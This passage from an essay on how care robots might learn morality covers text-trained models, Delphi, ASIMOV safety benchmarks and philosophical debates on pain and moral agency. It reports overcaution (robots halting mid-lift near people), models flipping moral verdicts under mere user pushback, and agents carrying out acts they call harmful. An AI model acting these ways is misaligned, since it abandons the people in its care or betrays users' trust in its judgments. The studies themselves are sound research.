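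So moral learning can begin before perception is fully solved, but the robot must already be able to tell a person from a doll or a heap of blankets, keep track of who is who, feel what its own arms are touching, and hear a cry or an answer. It learns from the signals these abilities provide. If it can't hear the man, his spoken corrections can't teach it anything. These abilities also pass the homunculus test, because none of them involves knowing that a fall is bad.

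The robot needs to solve other problems only for its own job. It should know what falls look like, which movements are dangerous for an old man's hip, and what he can reach from the floor. It doesn't need to understand battlefields or stock markets, but it does need to notice when something is outside its competence, so that it can stop and call a person. The reply from limited domains is weakest here, because the dangerous cases may look familiar, as when a man having a stroke on his exercise mat looks a lot like a man exercising.

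Engineers can't finish the rest beforehand, because what the robot has to recognise is already partly moral. An open door, a raised nightshirt and a photograph share no visual feature that makes them all cases of exposure. They belong together because people object to them for the same reason. Play and bullying, or resting on the floor and being left there, can also look alike to someone who doesn't know the people involved. A robot has to learn such categories along with the norms, from the same praise and protest. This requires human-like experience that is mainly social and comes from long acquaintance with one household and its habits. McDermott's argument is still right about a robot meant to cope with anything, since there will always be categories it hasn't met.

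The robot also has to learn what to ignore. If the man stretches on his mat at ten every morning and waves the robot's question away each time, its estimate of the probability that he has fallen might drop to 0.5%. Walking past then loses it 0.5 points on average and asking loses it 1, so it stops asking, which is what he wants. But if it has learned only that he lies on the mat at ten, it will also walk past on the morning of the stroke, whereas if it has learned what his exercises look like, it may notice that one of his arms isn't moving.

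## Learning morality from text instead of experience

A care robot that learns only in one household may have no experience of strokes when someone there has one. But people have written a great deal about strokes, falls, shame and what nurses owe their patients. Designers of general-purpose robots now commonly start with a model trained on such writing, which supplies the judgment, and engineers attach a body afterwards. Pitti proposed the opposite order, in which the robot first learns how its own movements change its sensations and learns ethics last.

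### From predicting words to moving an arm

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, shows how the parts fit together. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, and Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe the robotic part of the process, which builds on the usual training of a language model:

1. A model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Suppose a story continues "the neighbour walked in while he was half-dressed, and he felt ashamed". If the model gave "ashamed" a probability of 0.1, its error is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce such errors. At a probability of 0.3, the error would be about 1.2.
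2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If "ask him why he won't get up" scores 2 and "lift him anyway" scores 0, people should prefer the first answer about 88% of the time. The language model then learns by reinforcement to give answers with high scores.
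3. A version of the model that also handles video and sound becomes the robot's planner. It takes an instruction, observes the room and divides the task into steps.
4. For each step, the planner calls a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a short instruction into motor commands.
5. The planner watches the video to see how the step is going, then continues, tries again or stops.

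The robot's body is easy to replace. Parada reports that one version of the action model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with a person steering the robot by remote control. So whatever the planner has learned about shame did not depend on using a particular robot's arms.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports in the model card that the planner follows the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Those policies cover harmful text and images, so we can infer little from this result about how the robot would lift a person.

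In 2020, Turan, Schramowski and colleagues presented an early example, a talking robot called Alfie. People asked it moral questions, and it used a language model to compare each question with possible answers and choose the best match. Users who disagreed could offer a better answer for it to learn from.

Learning morality from text is bottom-up in the sense that the model picks up patterns from examples, so nobody has to write moral principles into the robot. But the examples record other people's experience. The model has never lifted anyone or had anyone flinch from its grip. The robot usually has its moral judgments before it starts practising with its arms, and that practice is about moving objects.

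### What 1.7 million judgments taught Delphi

Delphi, mentioned earlier as an example of "bottom-up" in the broader sense, is the most thorough test of moral learning from text. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say they taught it by example because AI systems have difficulty applying abstract rules to messy situations, and because using a large collection of other people's judgments reduces the influence of their own.

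They combined four existing datasets into 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, and used them to train a language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. Delphi takes a description such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and outputs a verdict, in this case "it's bad". It can also adjust to context. It accepts killing a bear to save a child, but not killing a bear to please a child. (It also calls throwing a meat ball rude.)

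On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, and GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% after seeing some examples. The comparison favours Delphi, because it had been trained on how this dataset labels judgments, while GPT-4 had received no examples. The models are also old now. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700 judgments, which may be more informative than the comparison. Most of what it needed must have come from its earlier training on ordinary text and common-sense questions.

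Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but roughly 6% of those about people's wealth or class. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. So some of Delphi's errors seem to come from treating a statement about what people are entitled to as one about what they actually get. This resembles the confusion of facts with norms that Boyles warned about.

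Delphi's annotators were mainly educated white Americans. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) argues that we need to know whose moral views such a system expresses. Delphi gets some foreign customs right, such as greeting people with a kiss on the cheek in France, but it labels eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. A care robot with this training might offend people in Chennai by doing things that are acceptable in Seattle.

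Delphi's builders don't think examples are enough. They asked people to correct its answers to about 78,000 questions from its public demonstration, which reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid version that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". The hybrid did 3.7% better on questions designed to trick Delphi, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, and 2% worse on ordinary ones. They compare the hybrid to John Rawls's method in moral philosophy, which uses principles and judgments about cases to correct each other.

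### From verdicts to physical danger

Delphi judges sentences, so somebody has to describe the lift to it first. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are closer to a robot's work. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* presents the original benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The paper also introduces robot constitutions, which are written rules that a model uses to decide whether an action is acceptable. A program derives the rules from the data. With the best of these constitutions, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with none.

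This approach is partly top-down and partly bottom-up. The robot applies written principles, but nobody had to choose them in advance. People can also read and change these principles, which is much harder to do with what a network has learned about shame.

For a later version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn injury reports from American emergency departments into short scenes. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her. The tested model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and judge what the robot's action would change. Five people labelled each scene, and the researchers discarded scenes on which the labellers disagreed too much.

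| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge how an action changes the danger | The same scenes | At most 74% correct |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | The same scenes | At most 66% correct |
| Find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
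| Point only to things that the robot can safely handle | 164 generated images with a stated limit, such as a maximum weight | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at identifying dangers than at choosing how to respond to them. They did worst when the answer depended on the robot's own body, and the leading models made the most errors about the shape and type of its gripper. These failures may not be permanent. Models did better when they had more time to reason, and the models that Jindal and colleagues trained on such problems outperformed all the leading ones.

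The tests are from September 2025, and models have improved since. Parada introduces a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses to give the action model an unsafe command, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu report that the new planner stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restarts it when the area is clear. That is sensible in a warehouse, but a care robot has to go near people to lift them.

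*LEASH* (2026) describes a related difficulty in which some models work smoothly in simulated scenes but become too cautious when real people are present. A robot that stops halfway through lifting someone may be acting cautiously by its own standards, but it leaves that person suspended in the air.

All of these measures concern physical safety. By the ASIMOV injury labels, a gentle lift in front of the neighbours would be harmless.

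### What text leaves out

Learning from text may work better for some parts of morality than for others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of thousands of people. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, how much we experience it through each sense, and how much we use our hands or other body parts to deal with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on features to do with movement. Models that had also learned from images gave ratings closer to people's on visual features.

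If that pattern holds for moral concepts, text should be a good source of information about humiliation but a poor one about grip. This would help with the proud man, who rarely cried out when the robot exposed him and so taught it almost nothing about closing the door. A model trained on novels, nursing manuals and hospital complaints has plenty of evidence that people hate being exposed, even when they say nothing at the time.

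A robot can't learn from text how hard it can press on a person's forearm without bruising it, but it can learn this from touch sensors and practice on dummies. The missing sensory knowledge therefore seems to be a reason to add other kinds of training, but a weak reason to think that the moral knowledge is worthless. Agreement with people's word ratings is also limited evidence, because a model could rate "shame" as unpleasant without grasping what is bad about it. Whether grasping this requires feeling is a separate question.

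### Giving in to disagreement

A robot with good judgment also has to stick to its judgments when someone objects for no good reason. The human feedback in step 2 can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 1,264 photographs of real situations and 600 computer-generated pictures. Each model judged whether the behaviour in an image was morally wrong, then answered again after the user disagreed without offering new evidence. On average, the models changed their verdicts on 23% of the photographs and 33% of the generated pictures.

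GPT-4o changed its verdict on 2.5% of the photographs, and InternVL3.5-38B on 65.6%. The five proprietary models averaged 7% and the open ones 34%. The earlier finding that models reversed 59% of their moral verdicts when contradicted came only from open models, so it probably overstates the problem for a robot that runs a leading commercial model.

When the user disagreed with them, most of the open models switched more often from accepting something to condemning it than from condemning to accepting. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, condemned 27% of the generated pictures at first and all of them after the user disagreed, which looks more like a malfunction than a revised judgement. LLaVA came to accept most of the generated pictures it had first condemned.

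A low rate of change isn't always good either, since the first verdict may be wrong. On the photographs, InternVL3.5-38B changed 61% of its correct verdicts and 72% of its incorrect ones after disagreement. If it started with 700 correct verdicts out of 1,000, it would lose about 429 of them and gain about 217, leaving roughly 488. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept most of their correct verdicts but almost never corrected a mistake.

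One remedy is to delete the conversation, have the model judge the image from scratch five times, and take a majority vote. This reduced InternVL3.5-38B's changes on the photographs from 65.6% to 7%. Another remedy is to make the model reason step by step from what it can see. This worked very well for some models but more than doubled another model's changes on the generated pictures.

Deleting the conversation does no harm in this experiment because the user never provides any information, but it could do a lot of harm in a home. If the nephew says that his uncle has just had a hip operation, a robot that ignores him and looks again won't learn this, because it will see the same man in the same chair. The experiment doesn't test whether any model can take in such facts and still resist a user who merely insists.

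### Knowing that an act is wrong and doing it anyway

A robot may not act on a moral verdict even when the verdict is stable and correct. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes tests in which many agents noticed a hazard but failed to plan and act safely. Outside robotics, the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called an act harmful when asked about it separately, but carried it out when working as an agent.

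Yoshida and Man's agents with only cognitive empathy had a similar gap, because their reward didn't depend on what they knew. A language model has learned a lot about what people consider wrong. But if its training on long tasks rewards finishing them, it may learn to finish even those it would describe as wrong if asked.

Designers can connect a model's moral judgments to a robot's behavior by having the model judge each action before the robot performs it. Jiang and colleagues mention that other researchers have used Delphi in this way to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. A robot constitution can likewise steer a planner. The judgment is only as good as the description the model receives. If the planner submits "move the man to his chair", the model will approve it, because the description leaves out the open door.

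### Two roadmaps

*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (Morasso, 2026) compares learning from text with learning through development. In the first approach, engineers adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, to control a robot. In the second, they build "baby robots" with a few basic abilities to sense, move and think, and people educate them over time. Morasso prefers the second approach and would eventually like to run it on neuromorphic chips, which combine memory and processing as brains do and use much less energy.

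Morasso's main argument is that intelligence is different from ethics and doesn't become ethics with more knowledge. Foundation models are "disembodied and ethically-agnostic" by design. Engineers can bias their training data towards good behaviour or add a system of values afterwards, but neither guarantees reliable conduct. People, by contrast, become sensitive to ethics by growing up in a body among others, aware of their own limits and of death. Morasso quotes Hermann Hesse's novel *Siddhartha*, whose hero says that knowledge can be conveyed but wisdom can't.

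The evidence on sycophancy and on the gap between judging and acting supports this argument better than Morasso does. A robot that had learned gentleness by lifting people would have its moral knowledge in the same policy that moves its arms, so it would have no separate verdict to ignore. It would also know one household well, and might learn that a man there jokes when he is in pain, which it could not learn from any general collection of text.

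But nobody has raised such a robot. Morasso reports no experiment and acknowledges that no solid general theory exists for designing algorithms for neuromorphic chips. The proposed starting point is an architecture that lets a robot perceive continuously and organise its memories, which is still a long way from knowing when to close a door. The demand for a guarantee also counts against both roadmaps, because growing up in a body among other people doesn't reliably make humans good.

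The best argument for foundation models is that they already work to some extent, and we can measure how well. Delphi's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models are ethically agnostic however much they learn, at least if the claim is about judgments and not understanding. Text also covers rare events that a robot shouldn't have to learn from experience, such as a child swallowing a pill. A robot on the developmental roadmap would have to make some of its mistakes on real people, whereas engineers can put a text-trained model through thousands of written emergencies before it interacts with anyone.

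The two roadmaps could also be combined. A robot might start with what people have written about care and then adjust to the man's own reactions, as Alfie let users correct its answers. Morasso calls the roadmaps "somehow complementary", but means that people would closely supervise the foundation models while researchers pursue the alternative. We don't yet know how well a robot that combined the two would do. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), no benchmark yet scores how well real robots fulfil what real users want over repeated sessions, which is roughly what looking after someone involves.

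### Are the writers the homunculus?

Millions of people who could already tell good from bad wrote the training text, and others labelled examples and compared answers. A critic could say that this only replaces the inner judge with the human judgments in the training data.

We can apply the same test to Delphi, where the ability we want to explain is judging everyday situations roughly as people do. Before training, the model must already be able to turn words into numbers, predict the next word, measure its error and adjust. None of this requires knowing that cruelty is bad. If the annotators had praised every cruelty and condemned every kindness, the same procedure would have trained Delphi to do likewise. So there is no homunculus inside the model, and the explanation of how it came to make its judgments isn't circular.

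Learning morality from text explains less than the roboticists wanted to explain. They hoped to show how a machine could develop a sense of right and wrong from experience that had no moral content. A text-trained model starts from the results of other people's moral learning, so describing its training doesn't explain how those people learned. Children also get much of their morality from what others tell them, but they can compare it with what happens when they pull someone's hair.

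The critic also complained that the understanding belongs to the designer, not the robot. If the robot learned from text, the understanding would belong mostly to the writers, who are far more numerous and disagree with one another. Jiang and colleagues count this as an advantage because it reduces the influence of any one team's values. But the team still chooses which datasets to use, whom to pay for labels and which errors to correct, so it has considerable influence over the robot's values even though it never wrote them down.

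Suppose the man in the bed once fell behind a closed door and lay there for hours, and would now rather have the neighbours see him half-dressed than have the door shut. Almost everything people have written about privacy would lead the robot to close it, but none of those writers knew him. To do better, the robot would have to notice that he becomes anxious whenever it closes the door, or ask him, and then give what it learns from him more weight than the text.

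## Whether moral learning requires experience like a human's

A care robot that has never felt anxious could learn that an elderly man grows anxious whenever it closes his door, and start leaving the door open. Many philosophers think such a robot would still lack something morality requires. They disagree about what, because "experience like a human's" can mean pain, bodily need, attachment to others or a whole life among people.

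A robot could also have each of these to a different degree. Suppose a heavy wardrobe tips over and bends the robot's arm back too far. There are three possibilities:

- Felt pain. The arm hurts, as it would for a person.
- A functional counterpart. The robot has a state that does what pain does in people. It pulls its arm free, protects it afterwards, keeps away from the wardrobe, and uses the episode to interpret a person's wince. But nothing hurts.
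- No counterpart. The robot records the angle of the joint, and this has no effect on what it seeks or avoids. Anything it knows about pain comes from what people have written or labelled.

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had an internal state that functioned like hunger, while Delphi's only information about hunger came from text. There is no good evidence that any machine has felt experience, so if morality requires it, there is no good evidence that any existing robot is moral.

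### What matters to a body

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argues that things matter to us only because we have bodies and needs. Heidegger thought that people normally encounter things as useful, inviting or threatening, and don't first see neutral objects and then attach a meaning to them. Some AI researchers tried to build programs on this idea. One program, Pengi, played a computer game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It had no map of the game and simply reacted to things like "the bee that is chasing me". Dreyfus objects that the programmers had decided in advance what would count as a threat and how Pengi would respond, so nothing in the game mattered to Pengi. The argument for a human-like body goes roughly like this:

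1. To act sensibly in an open-ended situation, an agent has to respond to whatever is significant in it.
2. What is significant for people depends on human bodies, with their needs, pleasures and pains, and on the culture people grow up in.
3. So a machine that is to respond to what is significant for people needs a detailed model of a body, needs and culture very much like ours.

Dreyfus thinks nobody has a realistic chance of building this. His argument is about intelligence in general, but it applies easily to morality. Being seen half-dressed matters to the man because he has a body that others can look at and grew up among people who cover theirs, whereas the idea of being naked doesn't apply to a steel robot.

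Still, the conclusion seems too strong. The robot has to respond to what matters to the man, but the same things don't obviously have to matter to the robot. A vet can learn that hens need to bathe in dust without ever wanting a dust bath. Dreyfus could reply that vets and hens have a lot in common, such as hunger and fear, and that a robot has no such similarities to build on. But language models have even less in common with people, and since 2007 they have become fairly good at picking out the facts that matter in a written situation. They did much worse at ranking possible actions in a picture, so Dreyfus may be right that they lack something. Even so, a model of a human body and its needs would be a functional counterpart, and the argument doesn't show that the machine has to feel anything.

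### Attachment and its chemistry

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, bases a similar doubt on biology. She relies on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of how morality arises in mammals:

1. Human morality grows out of caring. Mammals first care about their own safety and then about that of their young, and they feel anxious and awful when either is in danger.
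2. This caring depends on the chemistry of attachment in living bodies.
3. Robots have no living bodies, so they can't care about themselves and have no concern to extend to anyone else.
4. So robots lack the basis on which morality develops.

The argument's weak point is that it infers what caring requires from how mammals came to care. Yoshida and Man's agents had no chemistry of attachment, but they fed their partners once the partner's hunger counted in their own drive. Their own hunger mostly interfered with this. Malle, whose work Sharkey discusses, similarly suggests that robots would need less empathy than people because they would have less selfishness to restrain. So a functional counterpart of concern seems to be enough for moral behaviour, at least in simple tasks. It doesn't have to grow out of self-concern, but if it doesn't, someone has to build it in.

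Sharkey also asks how a robot could reflect on its actions and build its own moral framework if it can't feel guilt or regret. This question concerns emotion in general rather than pain or empathy specifically. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, for instance, thinks moral judgment depends on emotions such as anger and disapproval but doesn't require empathy.

She advises keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence. This advice is reasonable even if the biological argument fails, because the "ethical" robots she reviewed worked only in very narrow tests.

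### Must one have felt pain to know what is wrong with causing it?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent has to be sentient, which here means able to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that acts just as people do but feels nothing. If you ask it to get off your foot because it is hurting you, it moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. The argument can be set out as follows:

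1. To act for a moral reason, such as that something would hurt, an agent has to understand what is bad about being hurt.
2. Only a being that has felt pain can understand this.
3. Robots feel nothing.
4. So robots can't act for moral reasons, and they are neither moral agents nor responsible for what they do.

If this is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents, which can identify and resolve ethical problems, would have to be full ethical agents too. An agent would need some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of every kind. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and that someone who has never been poor can extrapolate from other kinds of suffering.

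In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) gives a reason to connect ethics with sentience. Conscious experiences often feel good or bad, even if only as mildly as the irritating hum of a fan, and a central concern of ethics is how our actions affect such experiences. This might suggest that a being without them can't grasp what ethics is about, but Torrance is mainly concerned with who deserves moral concern, which is a different question from who can show it. A newborn baby, for example, deserves concern but isn't a moral agent. Véliz thinks that every moral agent also deserves moral concern, which would rule out an unfeeling robot as a moral agent, but her opponents deny this link.

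Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended "mind-less morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil and is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The care robot qualifies if it responds to the man, can change what it is doing without a prompt, and can revise its own rules as it learns. They would call it accountable for a bruise because it caused the bruise, but responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions.

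Véliz replies that tornadoes also act without human help, and that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone we can praise or blame. The comparison is a little unfair, because tornadoes don't learn. But learning can be very simple, since the robot that learned to let go has only two numbers in its memory. Floridi and Sanders give us a useful way to decide which machine to repair or switch off, but they don't show that the machine understands anything.

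DeBaets takes a position between these two. She requires a moral agent to have a body, but it needn't resemble ours and could be spread over several places. The agent needs no soul or humanlike consciousness, and if it consistently behaves morally and keeps improving, she would count it as a moral agent "in a very real sense". She does require empathy, but describes it largely as using signs such as posture and tone of voice to detect what others need. The agent must also value those others, however, and Véliz says that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

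Semler (2025) replies in more detail in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that we think about other people's pain using a third-person concept, which doesn't include how pain feels from the inside. A robot could have this concept. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain is like.

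Semler also uses a test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer the verdict from the reason, identify the reason when given the verdict, and do both in similar new cases. Suppose the robot has learned that leaving the man half-dressed in front of visitors is wrong because it humiliates him. If a nurse later discusses his incontinence loudly while a neighbour is in the room, a robot that understands the first case should recognise that the same reason applies, even though he is fully dressed. These abilities don't seem to require feeling, and current language models could probably do much of this.

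This reply is convincing about concepts, but less convincing about what makes pain bad. Semler's robot has the information that causing pain is bad, but it has to take people's word for it or infer it from how hard they try to avoid burns. Someone who has burned a hand doesn't need to get that information from anybody else. The source of the information doesn't matter if understanding is a set of abilities, but no amount of information will be enough if understanding includes knowing first-hand what is bad about pain. This would be hard to settle by experiment, because both sides could expect the robot to pass the same tests.

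Véliz also makes a more testable claim, that robots without feelings would sometimes behave worse. They would have to rely on proxies for suffering, such as tears, and a robot that avoids making anyone cry won't vaccinate a child. Semler responds to a related argument, that morality can't be written down as rules, by saying that the problem is how people program machines, not a lack of consciousness. That is fair, but learning doesn't automatically solve the problem. The care robot that learned from the man's cries wasn't following a moral rule, and it still ignored his silent shame.

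### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They injure themselves repeatedly, partly because they don't feel the pain that would make them protect a wound while it heals. If we had to feel pain to recognise it in others, these people should be bad at recognising it.

*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 such patients with people who feel pain normally. The patients rated the pain in verbal descriptions about as highly as the comparison group did, and were about as likely to infer pain from faces. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt without any visible or audible sign of pain, they rated the pain lower, their ratings varied more, and they were less upset. Patients with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, a relationship the researchers didn't find in the comparison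 group.

In a later brain-scanning study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron showed pictures of other people in pain to patients born unable to feel it. Two brain regions that usually respond both to one's own pain and to other people's responded normally. This is a problem for Asada's plan, in which a robot must experience pain before it can develop empathy. People, at least, seem able to develop much of the same response without ever having felt pain.

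So it isn't necessary to have felt physical pain to recognise it or be moved by it. But the patients' one clear weakness, underestimating pain in the silent clips, would matter a lot in a care robot. A robot that can't feel pain might also underestimate what a man is going through if he has given up complaining. Paying more attention to his situation could partly make up for this, as empathy seems to have done for some of the patients.

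The patients don't show that a robot with no feelings at all could do as well. They have known fear, grief and embarrassment, and grew up among people who cared for them, so by Véliz's milder standard they have plenty to extrapolate from. Twelve is also a small sample, though the condition is so rare that researchers can't easily find a larger one.

### People who feel pain but show little concern

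Psychopathy is nearly the reverse. Psychopaths can feel pain, but they show little concern for others and little guilt. In *An fMRI Study of Affective Perspective Taking in Individuals with Psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high for psychopathy, as they looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful accidents. In the high scorers, the regions usually involved in pain responded normally when they imagined the accident happening to themselves, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to someone else.

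Being able to feel pain is therefore not enough to make someone care about another person's pain, even if they can vividly imagine having it. A robot that somehow came to feel real pain might still be indifferent to the man's.

It is less clear whether psychopaths lack moral understanding. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked 10 psychopathic offenders and 10 other offenders whether various acts would still be wrong if no rule forbade them. People normally say that hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class wouldn't. The psychopaths treated both kinds of act as seriously wrong, perhaps to make a good impression. To prevent this, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners how many acts on a list most people would consider wrong even without a rule, and asked them to pick out those acts. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well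 they did.

If psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care, we might call them bad moral agents and still hold them responsible. Semler thinks this is possible. It is also hard to attribute their conduct to any single deficit because, as Prinz points out, they are low in guilt and indifferent to punishment as well as low in empathy.

Philosophers have also drawn on autism, but they disagree about the facts. Jeanette Kennett holds that autistic people lack empathy but can reason morally, and concludes that moral agency doesn't require empathy. Elisa Aaltola holds that autistic people have strong affective empathy and weak cognitive empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse, and concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Autistic people differ a great deal from one another, so either generalisation is a weak basis for a theory of robots.

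The people in these comparisons lack only one or two things that most people have, while a robot lacks pain, fear, hunger, grief and a childhood. In people, any one of these may compensate for the absence of another, so we can't conclude that a robot could do without them all. Since everyone in these studies is conscious, the studies can't show whether an agent needs to feel anything at all.

### Advice from something that hasn't lived

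In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) is concerned with a whole life and not just the capacity to feel. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam lets his father die, his father's organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will most likely live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of his mortgage, and Charles, who takes an engineer's advice about his car.

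Adam's behaviour seems shallow, while Brian's and Charles's seems sensible. Sparrow's explanation, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, is that anybody could do Brian's sum for him, but that Adam's decision belongs to Adam. The argument continues roughly as follows:

1. Moral advice has authority only if the adviser can stand behind it, which depends on the life the adviser has led and on being capable of remorse.
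2. A machine has no such life, and we can't make sense of the idea that guilt has blighted it.
3. So a machine has no moral authority, and its decisions are never decisions *for it* in the way that Adam's is for him.

Suppose the care robot has lifted the man three times a day for two years. If it tells a new nurse that he gets frightened when someone lifts him from the left, she should listen. Her reason is the same one Charles has to trust his engineer, a good record. To have what Sparrow calls moral authority, though, the robot would have to be troubled by having dropped the man.

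This seems right about moral authority but less relevant to conduct, since Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. The example of Adam is also weaker evidence against machines than it appears, because he would be almost as shallow if he handed the decision to a committee of wise old doctors and then slept just as well.

Sparrow's account of remorse is harder to accept. He thinks we could attribute remorse only to a creature with a face and body about as expressive as ours, because otherwise we couldn't tell real remorse from a false show. But we readily believe that people born with facial paralysis feel remorse, judging by their words, their voices and what they do to make amends. Sparrow could reply that we trust these signs because we already know these people are human. That is probably true, but it would mean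 that our trust depends on knowing they are human, not on seeing an expressive face.

### Blame without pain

In an earlier paper, Sparrow argued that if a robot soldier committed a war crime, there might be nobody who deserved punishment for it. He reasoned that the robot couldn't deserve punishment because it couldn't suffer. In reply, The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accepts that such robots would feel no pain but argues that they could still deserve blame.

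The reply depends on "machine guilt", a functional counterpart of guilt. The robot represents that it has done something wrong and how serious it was, and uses both to change how it evaluates its possible actions. According to the article, blame has several functions, including marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. Blame can do both with a robot that recognises criticism, changes and says that it has changed, so such a robot deserves blame. People may need the pain of guilt to improve, but it is better if a robot can improve without it.

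One difficulty is that the robot that learned to let go already comes close to having machine guilt, since a bad score makes it less likely to hold on again. If we gave it a larger penalty for louder cries and a speaker that announced "I was wrong to hold on", it would have a rough version of all three parts, yet few of us would blame it. The Gradient's robots are much more sophisticated, since they revise their own beliefs and values and have some sensitivity to moral considerations. These abilities must therefore be most of what makes them blameworthy, which returns us to the question of whether a robot can have them without feeling.

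People seem willing to hold robots to account. In one experiment, a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had found only five items. Researchers were secretly controlling it, but 65% of players thought it was at least partly accountable. None said the same of a vending machine. The result shows how people react, but not whether the reaction is justified. Véliz regards punishing robots as mere staging and worries that it would let the people who design and use them escape blame.

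That worry would remain even if the robot could suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even robots with consciousness and emotions would not be responsible, because other people installed the robots' values. So felt experience may not be sufficient for responsibility, even if it is necessary.

### Could a robot feel pain?

In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Sharkey (2024) starts by distinguishing pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli that triggers a reflex. People can have either one without the other. Soldiers may not notice a wound until after the battle, and people who have lost a leg can feel pain where it used to be.

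Since animals can't report pain, biologists look for a combination of signs. Brain areas that control motivation should process the signal from the injury. Breathing or heart rate may change, the animal may guard or rub the wound, and painkillers should reduce these effects. In one set of experiments, researchers injected some trout with bee venom or vinegar and others with harmless salt water, and handled the rest without injecting them. The fish that received venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress, and stopped when the researchers gave them morphine. Some biologists still think this behavior was only a reflex.

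Sharkey argues that robots meet few of these criteria, since they have no nervous system and painkillers would not affect them. But engineers could easily build a robot to pass several of the behavioural tests. Suppose again that the robot is programmed to keep its battery at 80% and that crossing a spiked floor to reach the charger carries a penalty of 20 points. At 30%, charging to 80% is worth 50 points, so the robot crosses. At 70%, it is worth only 10, so the robot stays where it is. It seems to weigh pain against need, which biologists count as a sign of pain in animals. A line of code that cut the penalty to 5 would act like a painkiller, and the robot would cross at 70% too. This behaviour gives us little reason to think that the spikes hurt the robot. Passing the same tests is better evidence of pain in fish, because nobody designed fish to pass them and because fish have nerves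 and ancestors in common with us.

John Danaher disagrees. His view, ethical behaviourism, is that a robot that behaves roughly like an animal with moral status should have that status too, whatever is going on inside it. Jilles Smids replies that we should consider why a robot dog yelps when kicked, and that the most likely explanation is that somebody designed it to. Smids seems to be right, because behaviour is evidence of pain only if pain is a good explanation of it.

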